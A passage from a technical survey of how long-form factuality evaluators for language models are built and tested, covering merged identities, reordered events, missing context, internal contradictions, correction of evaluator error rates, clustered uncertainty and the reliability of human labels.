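| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Of the two open models, Tulu scored 8.7 points lower on D-FActScore than on FActScore, and Llama scored 16.4 points lower. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept its individual facts accurate, while Tulu was better at keeping people apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. All three models are old, and current ones may mix people up less often.

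The human version of the test cost $2 per biography, with the relevant Wikipedia pages supplied. An automatic version, in which GPT-3.5 groups the facts and ChatGPT checks them, ranked the three models in the same order but missed much of the mixing. It put the gap between Llama's two scores at 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 in the human version. Its count of biographies was within 0.1 of the human figure for every model, so the grouping step is probably not the main reason it missed the mixing.

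D-FActScore also needs a knowledge source that is already divided by person. Wikipedia is, but on the open web an evaluator would first have to work out whether, say, a LinkedIn profile and a list of academic papers belong to the same researcher.

### True events in the wrong order

Chiang and Lee note that D-FActScore would miss the error in a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Splitting the sentence produces two true facts and loses the false causal link. An extractor could avoid this by keeping the causal statement as a separate claim, but only when the text states the cause outright.

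In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) study causes that a text implies but doesn't state. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If a writer puts the outing first, readers will probably conclude that it provoked the violence, even though each event did happen.

Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, paired with the source texts. For each summary, they made four deceptive versions:

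1. GPT-4o mini listed the summary's events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the list until a chosen share of event pairs was in the wrong order. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events puts 10% of the pairs in the wrong order.
3. GPT-4o mini wrote the new version one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the text so far.

The share of reversed pairs sets the difficulty. It is 80% to 90% in the "easy" versions and 5% to 15% in the "extreme" ones, which differ little from the truth. Human checkers found that nearly all of the 200 deceptive texts they reviewed had changed the meaning while keeping the core events intact.

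The table gives each evaluator's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a true summary above a deceptive one. Random guessing gives 50%. Every evaluator except AlignScore used GPT-4o mini.

| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| One judgement of the whole text | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
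| DoveScore | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore does no better than guessing, as expected when the true and deceptive texts contain the same facts. Wang and colleagues' ElementCheck keeps the links within a sentence but judges each sentence separately, so it would probably miss a reordered story too.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' remedy. A model separates events from descriptive facts, such as that octopuses have three hearts, and checks both kinds against the source. It then sorts the correct events twice, once by when they happen in the source and once by when they happen in the text under test. The score is

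α × *E* × *O* + (1 − α) × *D*,

where *E* and *D* are the shares of events and descriptive facts that are correct, *O* is the share of event pairs in the right order, and α is the proportion of all the facts that are events.

Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptive facts, all correct. If 7 of the 28 event pairs are reversed, its DoveScore is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2, or 0.80. If only three pairs are reversed, the score is 0.91, and a few mistakes by the fact checker could hide the difference. But one of those three reversals may shift the blame from Mike to Amy. DoveScore counts every pair equally, which may help explain why it does so poorly on the extreme versions.

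Zheng and colleagues emphasise DoveScore's lead of nearly 15 points over FActScore. But it leads the same model, GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text by only one point. That is a small gain for three extra steps, although the steps do show whether the problem is a wrong fact or a wrong order. GPT-4o mini is also a weak judge by 2026 standards. MontageLie's deceptions are deliberate, so the results don't show how often models put events in the wrong order by accident.

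### Missing context

Min and colleagues give an example in which the problem is an omission. In a short biography of Mary I, who became queen of England in 1553, a model wrote that her father annulled his marriage to her mother, that Mary lost her place in the line of succession, and that her half-brother Edward became king in 1547. Nothing in the biography is wrong, but it doesn't explain how Mary became queen after being excluded from the succession.

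The biography omits an act of Parliament from the 1540s that put Mary back in line for the throne, behind Edward. Without it, a reader would assume that she was still excluded when Edward became king, when she was actually next in line. Min and colleagues use this example to show that the boundary between precision and recall is blurry, since the omission also creates a false belief. They warn that FActScore may not suit human writing that deceives by implication.

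A recall measure, such as Jafari and colleagues', would detect the gap if its reference facts included Mary's return to the succession. But recall only records that a fact is missing, and most missing facts mislead nobody. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), which deals with misleading news, proposes writing out the fact that an article omits so that a model can reason about how it relates to the rest of the article. This addresses whether the omission misleads, but it still depends on finding other coverage that includes the missing fact.

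People who know the subject can spot misleading omissions directly. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes ten weeks in which staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. The staff prepared benchmark answers and annotated by hand the chatbots' responses to 22 questions, on topics ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They assessed the responses for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

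Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But where rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models gave a single answer without the necessary caveats, as if one nation's rules applied everywhere.

An answer about prescription charges could pass a claim-by-claim check and still mislead. The National Health Service charges for prescriptions in England but not in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. If a response says only that patients pay a charge, a search will readily find an official page that supports the claim, but a patient in Wales would wrongly think they had to pay.

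Full Fact's approach works because its staff decided in advance which caveats a good answer needs. Like a short-claim benchmark, it relies on stored answers that people have to write and keep up to date. Repeating the questions daily also helps, since an answer may include a caveat one day and omit it the next. But 22 questions are too few for a good estimate of how common missing context is.

A larger study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, gives a better idea of how common these errors are. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 news answers from four chatbots. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Lack of context was a problem in 14% and factual inaccuracy in 20%. Some answers may have had both, so the share that only a check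 for context would catch could be well below 14%.

### Contradictions within a response

Claims in distant parts of a response may also contradict each other. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, defines two claims as contradictory only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions, they cannot both be true, and the model has withdrawn neither by the end of the answer. One example is a response that counts six circles in an image but then lists three on the left and four on the right.

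Checking claims one at a time catches many contradictions. If a response gives two birth years for one person, a good source will support at most one of them. But this method can miss a contradiction when different sources support the conflicting claims, as could happen with the conflicting figures for smartphone growth in 2015.

Looking for contradictions is also useful when no evidence exists, because at least one of two incompatible claims must be false even if neither can be verified.

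Comparing every pair of claims is difficult because there are so many pairs. A response with 40 claims has 780, and one with 100 has 4,950. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, avoids this by having a model extract 5 to 15 key statements from a response and look for contradictions in the whole list at once. This takes little compute, but it would miss most of the possible conflicts in a long report.

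Some models are much better than others at detecting contradictions between claims. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a test with 380 sets of contradictory statements about the positions of imaginary places. GPT-4o detected the inconsistency in 15% of the sets, and o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in 99%. Contradictions scattered through pages of ordinary prose may be harder to find.

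### Judging claims against shared evidence

A more formal approach calculates the probability of all the claims together. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) starts by giving each claim a 50% chance of being true and each retrieved passage a 99% chance. A language model then estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and how strongly. A program combines these estimates and accepts the claims that are more likely true than false.

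In one example, a passage supports a claim with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. The claim's chance of being true falls to 32%. When a third passage contradicts the second, the chance rises to 59%. An ordinary verifier has no set procedure for weighing conflicting sources in this way.

Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels. These are the results with Llama 3.1 70B, where the error is the average difference from the human factual precision:

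| Method | Passages compared with each claim | F1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | Those retrieved for that claim | 0.73 | 16 points |
| VeriScore's prompt | Those retrieved for that claim | 0.64 | 27 points |
| FactReasoner 1 | Those retrieved for that claim | 0.71 | 23 points |
| FactReasoner 2 | Those retrieved for any claim | 0.83 | 11 points |
| FactReasoner 3 | Those retrieved for any claim, plus links between passages | 0.83 | 11 points |

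When FactReasoner used the same evidence as the other methods, it did no better than FActScore's prompt. It improved when a passage found for one claim could also count for or against the others. An ordinary verifier that could read all the passages might also improve, but the comparison doesn't include one. On four sets of responses without human labels, FactReasoner's scores were broadly similar to those of existing methods.

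Sharing evidence across claims requires many more model calls. The biographies average 31 claims, with up to three passages retrieved for each, so an average biography could have up to 93 different passages. FActScore's method needs about 31 model calls to judge the claims, while FactReasoner 2 could need nearly 2,900 and FactReasoner 3 more than 11,000. Duplicate passages reduce these numbers, but FactReasoner 3 still adds many calls for no measurable gain here.

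FactReasoner also has no direct links between claims. Two claims affect each other only through passages relevant to both, and *FactCorrector* (2026), a later system for correcting responses, keeps this arrangement. FactReasoner might still catch some merged identities. For example, a passage giving the football coach's birth year could count against the claim that Dick Hanley was born in 1936, provided the model treats the passage as being about the same man. But the method cannot represent the order of events or a missing caveat.

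### Whether readers agree on what a passage implies

All these remedies require someone to decide what a passage conveys beyond its individual claims, and people may disagree. Agreement was good in the D-FActScore study, though the sample was small. Two annotators read the same ten biographies from each model and judged how many people a reader would think each one described. They agreed on nine of the ten for Llama and Tulu, and on all ten for ChatGPT.

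The annotators agreed less on the individual facts. They agreed on 74.4% of them for Llama, 85.3% for Tulu and 84.2% for ChatGPT, all lower than in the original FActScore study. Llama mixed facts about different people the most, and a single disagreement about which page matches a group of facts can change many verdicts at once.

For MontageLie, two annotators agreed completely on whether reordering had changed the texts' meaning, but they compared only five sets of texts, and one of them was an author of the paper. They also had the original summary beside each altered one. Noticing that a story implies the wrong cause is probably harder without a correct version to compare it with.

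People can also miss contradictions. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), a language model wrote contradictions into documents, and annotators found only 17 of 40 conditional contradictions. The paper treats this as evidence that the contradictions were subtle, but some of the generated examples may not have contained a real contradiction.

An evaluator could reduce such disagreement by writing out the implication before judging it. "Amy's outing with John led to Mike's violence" is a short claim, and a verifier could check it against the source much as a FEVER system would. Annotators could then judge separately whether the passage implies the claim and whether the claim is true, and the evaluator could report their disagreement on each question. Choosing which implications to write out is harder, because a long response has thousands of pairs of claims and most of them imply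 nothing of interest.

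## Testing the evaluator

FEVER comes with labels for its claims, but a long-form evaluator has to produce new labels for every response. Developers therefore have to test the evaluator too, by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on the same kind of text.

### Right about each claim or right on average

An evaluator that judges individual claims accurately won't necessarily produce an accurate average score, or vice versa. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are supported. An evaluator that wrongly accepts eight claims and makes no other mistakes gives a score of 68%. Another that wrongly accepts ten and wrongly rejects ten makes 20 mistakes but gives a score of exactly 60%.

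Min and colleagues automated FActScore in 2023 with evaluators that retrieve five passages from the Wikipedia page of the person the text describes, then ask a language model whether a fact is true or false. One version used ChatGPT, and another used a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The LLaMA version added a second check, which hides each word of the fact in turn and estimates from Wikipedia text how likely that word is, and it passed a fact only if both checks accepted it. For example, LLaMA accepted the unsupported fact that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, but the second check rejected it because a passage describes him as Canadian.

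The table compares the two versions on the biographies that people had labelled. F1 measures how well each version identifies unsupported facts.

| | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's | PerplexityAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision, human labels | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Factual precision, ChatGPT as evaluator | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Factual precision, LLaMA with second check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
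| F1, ChatGPT as evaluator | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| F1, LLaMA with second check | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |

As an evaluator, ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than LLaMA for all three models tested: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. But most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so its scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were 5.1 and 6.8 points too high. LLaMA both accepted unsupported facts and rejected supported ones. These mistakes nearly cancelled out for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, leaving errors of 1.4 and 0.4 points, but its score for PerplexityAI was 9.9 points too low.

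These evaluators are now outdated, but the way Min and colleagues summarised them is still instructive. They report an error below 2%, but this holds only if one picks the better evaluator for each model that wrote the text. For a new model, that choice requires human labels. They recommend running both evaluators and reporting the correlation between them, which was 0.99 across 13 sets of biographies.

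A high correlation between two evaluators shows that they rank models alike, but it doesn't show that either gives the right score. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilds FActScore with open models and rescores the same biographies. Across ten models, the new scores had a correlation above 0.99 with those from both older versions, so someone choosing between models could use any of the three. But the versions differed widely on how much of GPT-4's text was right. Its biographies got 73.1% from the ChatGPT version, 59.9% from the LLaMA version and 50.1% from the new one.

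### What current verifiers achieve

Wan and colleagues tested FaStfact on FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-labelled answers. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same set to compare older evaluators, large models working from memory, and a new verifier, also called EAVer. The verifier groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses the evidence within a group. It needs about three searches per response, compared with 19 for VeriScore. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

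| Verifier | Searches for evidence | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| SAFE | Yes | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | Yes | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| FActScore's method | Yes | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| EAVer, with Qwen3 8B | Yes | 74.1 | 35.9% |

Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Some of these may be true claims that the annotators could not confirm. The table also covers only claims whose wording a program could match to a human-labelled claim. FActScore's method split the text so differently from the annotators that its row may cover an unrepresentative part of the text. Claude Opus 4.8 would probably have done better with search, and newer models may do better still.

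Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a macro-F1 of 86.0 in 2025 on Seo and colleagues' corrected set of examples, which supplies the evidence. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt, an easy step that many evaluators skip, improved 11 of the 12 language models they tested.

### How mistakes distort the score

Let *p* be a writer's true factual precision, *a* the share of supported claims that the evaluator accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. The observed score is then

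observed = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Suppose *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.30, slightly better than EAVer's rate. A writer with a true precision of 90% would get an observed score of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 88.5%. A writer with a true precision of 70% would get 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 75.5%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 13 points in the observed scores.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

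observed = *b* + *p* × (*a* − *b*).

The evaluator multiplies every gap between writers by *a* − *b*, here 0.65. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the direction of the error depends on the writer. The observed score is right only when

*p* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*),

which is about 86% in this example. Writers below that level get scores that are too high, and writers above it get scores that are too low. A perfect writer would score 95%, so an evaluator that flattered last year's models may underrate this year's.

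This shrinkage occurs in practice. When Lage and Ostermann used Google's Gemma to judge the human-labelled FActScore facts, the three AI writers scored 48.8%, 60.0% and 67.3%. Those scores span 18.5 points, while the true scores span 29, from 42.5% to 71.5%. An evaluator that accepted about 85% of true facts (*a*) and 22% of false ones (*b*) would produce almost the same three scores as Gemma.

### Correcting the score

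If *a* and *b* are known, solving the equation for *p* gives a corrected score:

*p* = (observed − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models that grade other models. To estimate *a* and *b*, people label a sample of claims that the evaluator has also judged.

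Suppose annotators label 300 random claims by one model and find 240 supported and 60 unsupported. The evaluator accepts 228 of the 240 supported claims (95%) and 18 of the 60 unsupported ones (30%). Across thousands of other claims by the same model, the evaluator accepts 82%. Correcting for its error rates gives a score of (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 80%.

This result is uncertain because the labelled sample is small. Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

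[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* − *b*)²,

where *o* is the observed score, *n* is the number of claims that only the evaluator judged, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims in the labelled sample. If *n* is very large, the 95% interval in the example is about ±4.9 points.

The 300 human labels also give an estimate by themselves, since 240 of 300 is 80%, with an interval of ±4.5 points. The correction has therefore made the result slightly less precise than ignoring the evaluator altogether. A method called PPI++ uses both sources of information:

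*p* = share supported in the labelled sample + λ × (evaluator's average on all claims − its average on the labelled sample).

The weight λ depends on how closely the evaluator's verdicts follow the human ones. In the example, the best λ is about 0.7 and the interval narrows to ±3.3 points. When *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared PPI++ with the 1978 formula, PPI++ was also more efficient, according to Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

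The older formula has one advantage over PPI++, which needs fresh labels for each model. Because *a* and *b* describe the evaluator, a developer might measure them once and reuse them for every new model.

### When the correction fails

The correction divides by *a* − *b*, so it multiplies any noise in the observed score by about 1.5 when the difference is 0.65 and by 10 when it is 0.1. The correction is also unreliable when the sample contains few unsupported claims. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommend titles that are missing from a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the labelled sample contained only three missing titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. A long-form evaluator has the same problem when the model it tests makes few unsupported claims. If 95% of a model's claims are supported, a sample of 100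 labelled claims will include only about five unsupported ones.

A more serious problem is that *a* and *b* can differ between writers, as FActScore's results show. The LLaMA version widened the gap between InstructGPT and ChatGPT from 15.8 points to 17.6, but cut the gap between ChatGPT and PerplexityAI from 13.2 points to 2.9. If *a* and *b* had been the same for every writer, both gaps would have shrunk by the same proportion. Correcting PerplexityAI's score with rates measured on ChatGPT's biographies would therefore have given a wrong score.

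Fiedler found a case in which reusing the rates made a bad comparison worse. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology exam questions, and Mistral Large graded them. These are the results for Gemma's lead over Qwen:

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| 1978 formula, same rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
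| 1978 formula, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The grader judged both models' answers poorly, but it was much worse on Gemma's, where *a* − *b* was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using the same rates for both models gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign, and even PPI++ overstated Gemma's lead. Exam questions are not long-form claims, and a better grader would cause less error, but the shared correction also failed on the study's maths questions. There, the grader's rates did not differ significantly between the models, which were practically tied, yet the correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with an interval that excluded zero.

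### Claims in one response are not independent

The intervals above assume that each claim is independent evidence. But claims from one response share a subject and often a search result, so a single mistake can affect many of them. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get ten claims wrong, and an evaluator that finds the wrong Wikipedia page may reject ten correct ones.

The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect measures how much information this costs. As *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it, the formula is

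design effect = 1 + ρ × (*n* − 1),

where *n* is now the number of claims per response and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same response. With 35 claims per response, as in ChatGPT's biographies, and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 34, or 7.8. An evaluation of 100 responses then has 3,500 claims but only as much information as 3,500 / 7.8, or about 450, independent ones. For a score of 80%, the 95% interval is ±3.7 points, not the ±1.3 that 3,500 independent claims would give.

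The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and an evaluator should estimate it from the data. But at that value, longer responses add almost nothing:

| Responses | Claims per response | Total claims | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 3,500 | 449 |
| 100 | 70 | 7,000 | 473 |
| 200 | 35 | 7,000 | 897 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much the standard error changes on real tests when the calculation allows for grouped questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the groups. Allowing for the groups made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that asks each question in several languages, and 1.1 times as large on another reading test with only three or four questions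 per passage.

The clustered standard error that Miller recommends does not need a separate estimate of ρ:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/*N*²) × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)].

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *N* is the total number of claims, *s* is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, and *s̄* is the average of *s*. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different claims from the same response. If claims in a response tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the resulting standard error grows. For a score like FActScore, which averages over responses, the spread of the per-response scores is enough to calculate the standard error.

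Such formulas need a reasonable number of groups, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that clustered intervals can fail on small evaluations and proposes a Bayesian model of the groups instead.

Comparing two models on the same prompts recovers some precision, because hard prompts tend to be hard for both. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference.

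### How reliable the human labels are

All these tests treat human labels as correct. *DeepFact* tested that assumption on AI-written research reports. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory, who wrote research questions in areas where they had published as first authors. Deep research systems answered the questions, and each specialist chose three of the reports to check. A quarter of the claims they saw were hidden tests with known answers. The specialists knew about these tests and knew that full payment depended on passing them.

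The researchers created 120 of the 143 hidden claims by adding an error to a real sentence, such as a reversed cause or a finding stretched beyond its evidence. The other 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources clearly supported. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, while marking every one as unsupported would have scored 84%. They must have missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 errors, depending on how many of the supported claims they misjudged. Their accuracy on ordinary claims could be quite different, because far fewer of those are false.

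Labels for simpler texts are better but still imperfect. When Seo and colleagues re-examined 344 suspicious examples from existing benchmarks, two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of them. In the examples they finally classed as ambiguous, the most common causes were incomplete context in the source document (38%), unclear wording (30%), and dependence on outside knowledge (20%), such as whether "Red Devils" means Manchester United.

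Few datasets have human labels for claims in long AI-written text, and each has a weakness:

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's human labels | About 500 biographies by three old models | 26 to 41 facts per biography on average | One kind of text, checked only against Wikipedia |
| Factcheck-Bench | 94 answers to open questions | 678 claims | Small, with no stored reasons for the labels |
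| FaStFact-Bench | 400 long answers | 6,953 claims | Annotators started from one evaluator's output |
| DeepFact-Bench | 20 research reports | 944 sentences | AI verifiers helped to revise the labels |

Wang and colleagues' FastFact-Sent inherits any mistakes in the FaStFact-Bench labels.

Stored reasons let a later reader see why a label might be wrong. For instance, SciFact marks the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported. The stored evidence covers only common variants of the CHEK2 gene, but the same study reports a higher estimated risk for a rare one. DeepFact's verifier rejected the claim, which counted as an error because it contradicted the label.

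The verifier disagreed with 36 of 200 labels in a sample from Factcheck-Bench, and the researchers attributed 32 of the disagreements to wrong labels. Re-examining only the disagreements favours the verifier. It can raise the verifier's measured accuracy but never lower it, because mistakes that the verifier shares with the labels are not checked. The researchers themselves also judged the Factcheck-Bench cases.

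### Audit-then-Score

*DeepFact* proposes a benchmark whose labels can change. Its Audit-then-Score method starts with human labels and repeats four steps:

1. A verifier judges every claim in the current version of the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the stored label, it submits evidence and an explanation.
3. An auditor compares this with the stored reasoning and accepts the change if the new case is stronger.
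4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the verifier's score is its agreement with that version.

After their unaided first attempt, the specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger verifier each time. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The researchers conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than when they annotate alone.

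The study had no comparison group that rechecked the same claims without a verifier, so part of the improvement may come from simply looking again. But the pattern of changes in the first audit suggests that the verifier's evidence helped:

| Expert's first verdict | Verifier's verdict | Share of hidden claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 44.8% | All |
| Wrong | Right | 28.0% | 80% |
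| Right | Wrong | 16.1% | 83% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | None |

Experts accepted most of the good corrections and rejected most of the bad ones. The method's main limit, shown in the last row, is that if the expert and the verifier make the same mistake, nothing triggers an audit, and the error remains until a different verifier challenges it.

The researchers' own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, summarises them, and then asks each document detailed questions about the claim. On the test set of 621 sentences from 15 reports, all the systems below used GPT-4.1:

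| Verifier | Accuracy | Share of supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% |

DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2% accuracy with GPT-5. About 59% of the test sentences are supported, so always answering "supported" would have been more accurate than either VeriScore or SAFE. These older evaluators read only search snippets and rejected a sentence if any part of it failed. DeepFact-Eval is expensive, costing $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or $0.21 per claim when it checks ten together.

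However, the comparison is biased because some of the labels reflect arguments that DeepFact-Eval made as the challenger in the last two audits. No other system beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, which are a more reliable test because their answers don't depend on any verifier.

This bias could grow. The researchers plan to have AI agents do most of the future auditing, and they acknowledge that repeated updates could tune the labels to the models' reasoning style and search habits. An auditor with the same blind spots as the challenger would approve its mistakes, and a verifier that later gave the correct verdict would be marked wrong. To guard against this, the researchers monitor accuracy on the hidden claims, publish numbered versions, and bring experts back once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. Accuracy on the hidden claims can reveal a decline in catching the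 kinds of errors that people planted, but drift on broader or more disputed claims could go unnoticed.

### A procedure for testing an evaluator

A developer who wants to compare two models on long answers could test the evaluator as follows:

1. **Sample.** Choose at least 100 prompts from the intended use and have both models answer all of them. Label a few claims from every response instead of every claim from a few. At a correlation of 0.2, three labels from each of 100 responses are worth about 214 independent ones, while 30 labels from each of ten responses are worth only 44. For a score of 80%, that is the difference between an interval of ±5 points and one of ±12.
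2. **Label.** Have people judge the claims before they see the evaluator's verdicts. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the automatic verdict, and the paper concedes that this pulls the labels towards it. Keep "refuted" and "not enough information" separate, and store the evidence behind each label. Mix in some true and some false claims with known answers to measure how often the annotators themselves are wrong. On a few responses, annotators should also look for claims that the extractor missed or changed.
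3. **Compare claim by claim.** For each model, calculate the share of supported claims that the evaluator accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. If good writing leaves too few unsupported claims, label extra claims that the evaluator rejected, and weight the results so that these don't count more than their share.
4. **Compare model by model.** Check whether the evaluator's average for each model matches the human average on the same claims, and whether it gets the gap between the models right. If the acceptance rates differ between the models, correct each score with that model's own labels.
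5. **Report the uncertainty.** Draw prompts at random with replacement several thousand times, keeping both models' responses and labels for each prompt together, and repeat the whole calculation on every draw. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the interval. *DeepFact* resampled whole reports in this way and put its verifier 14.7 points ahead of GPT-Researcher, with an interval from 7.4 to 23.3. With only 15 reports, even that wide interval is probably too narrow.
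6. **Publish the raw and corrected scores together**, with the acceptance rates and the number of labels behind them. If the interval for the gap between the models includes zero, the test has not shown which one is more accurate. Repeat the labelling when the writer, the extractor, the verifier or the knowledge source changes, since any of these can change the acceptance rates.
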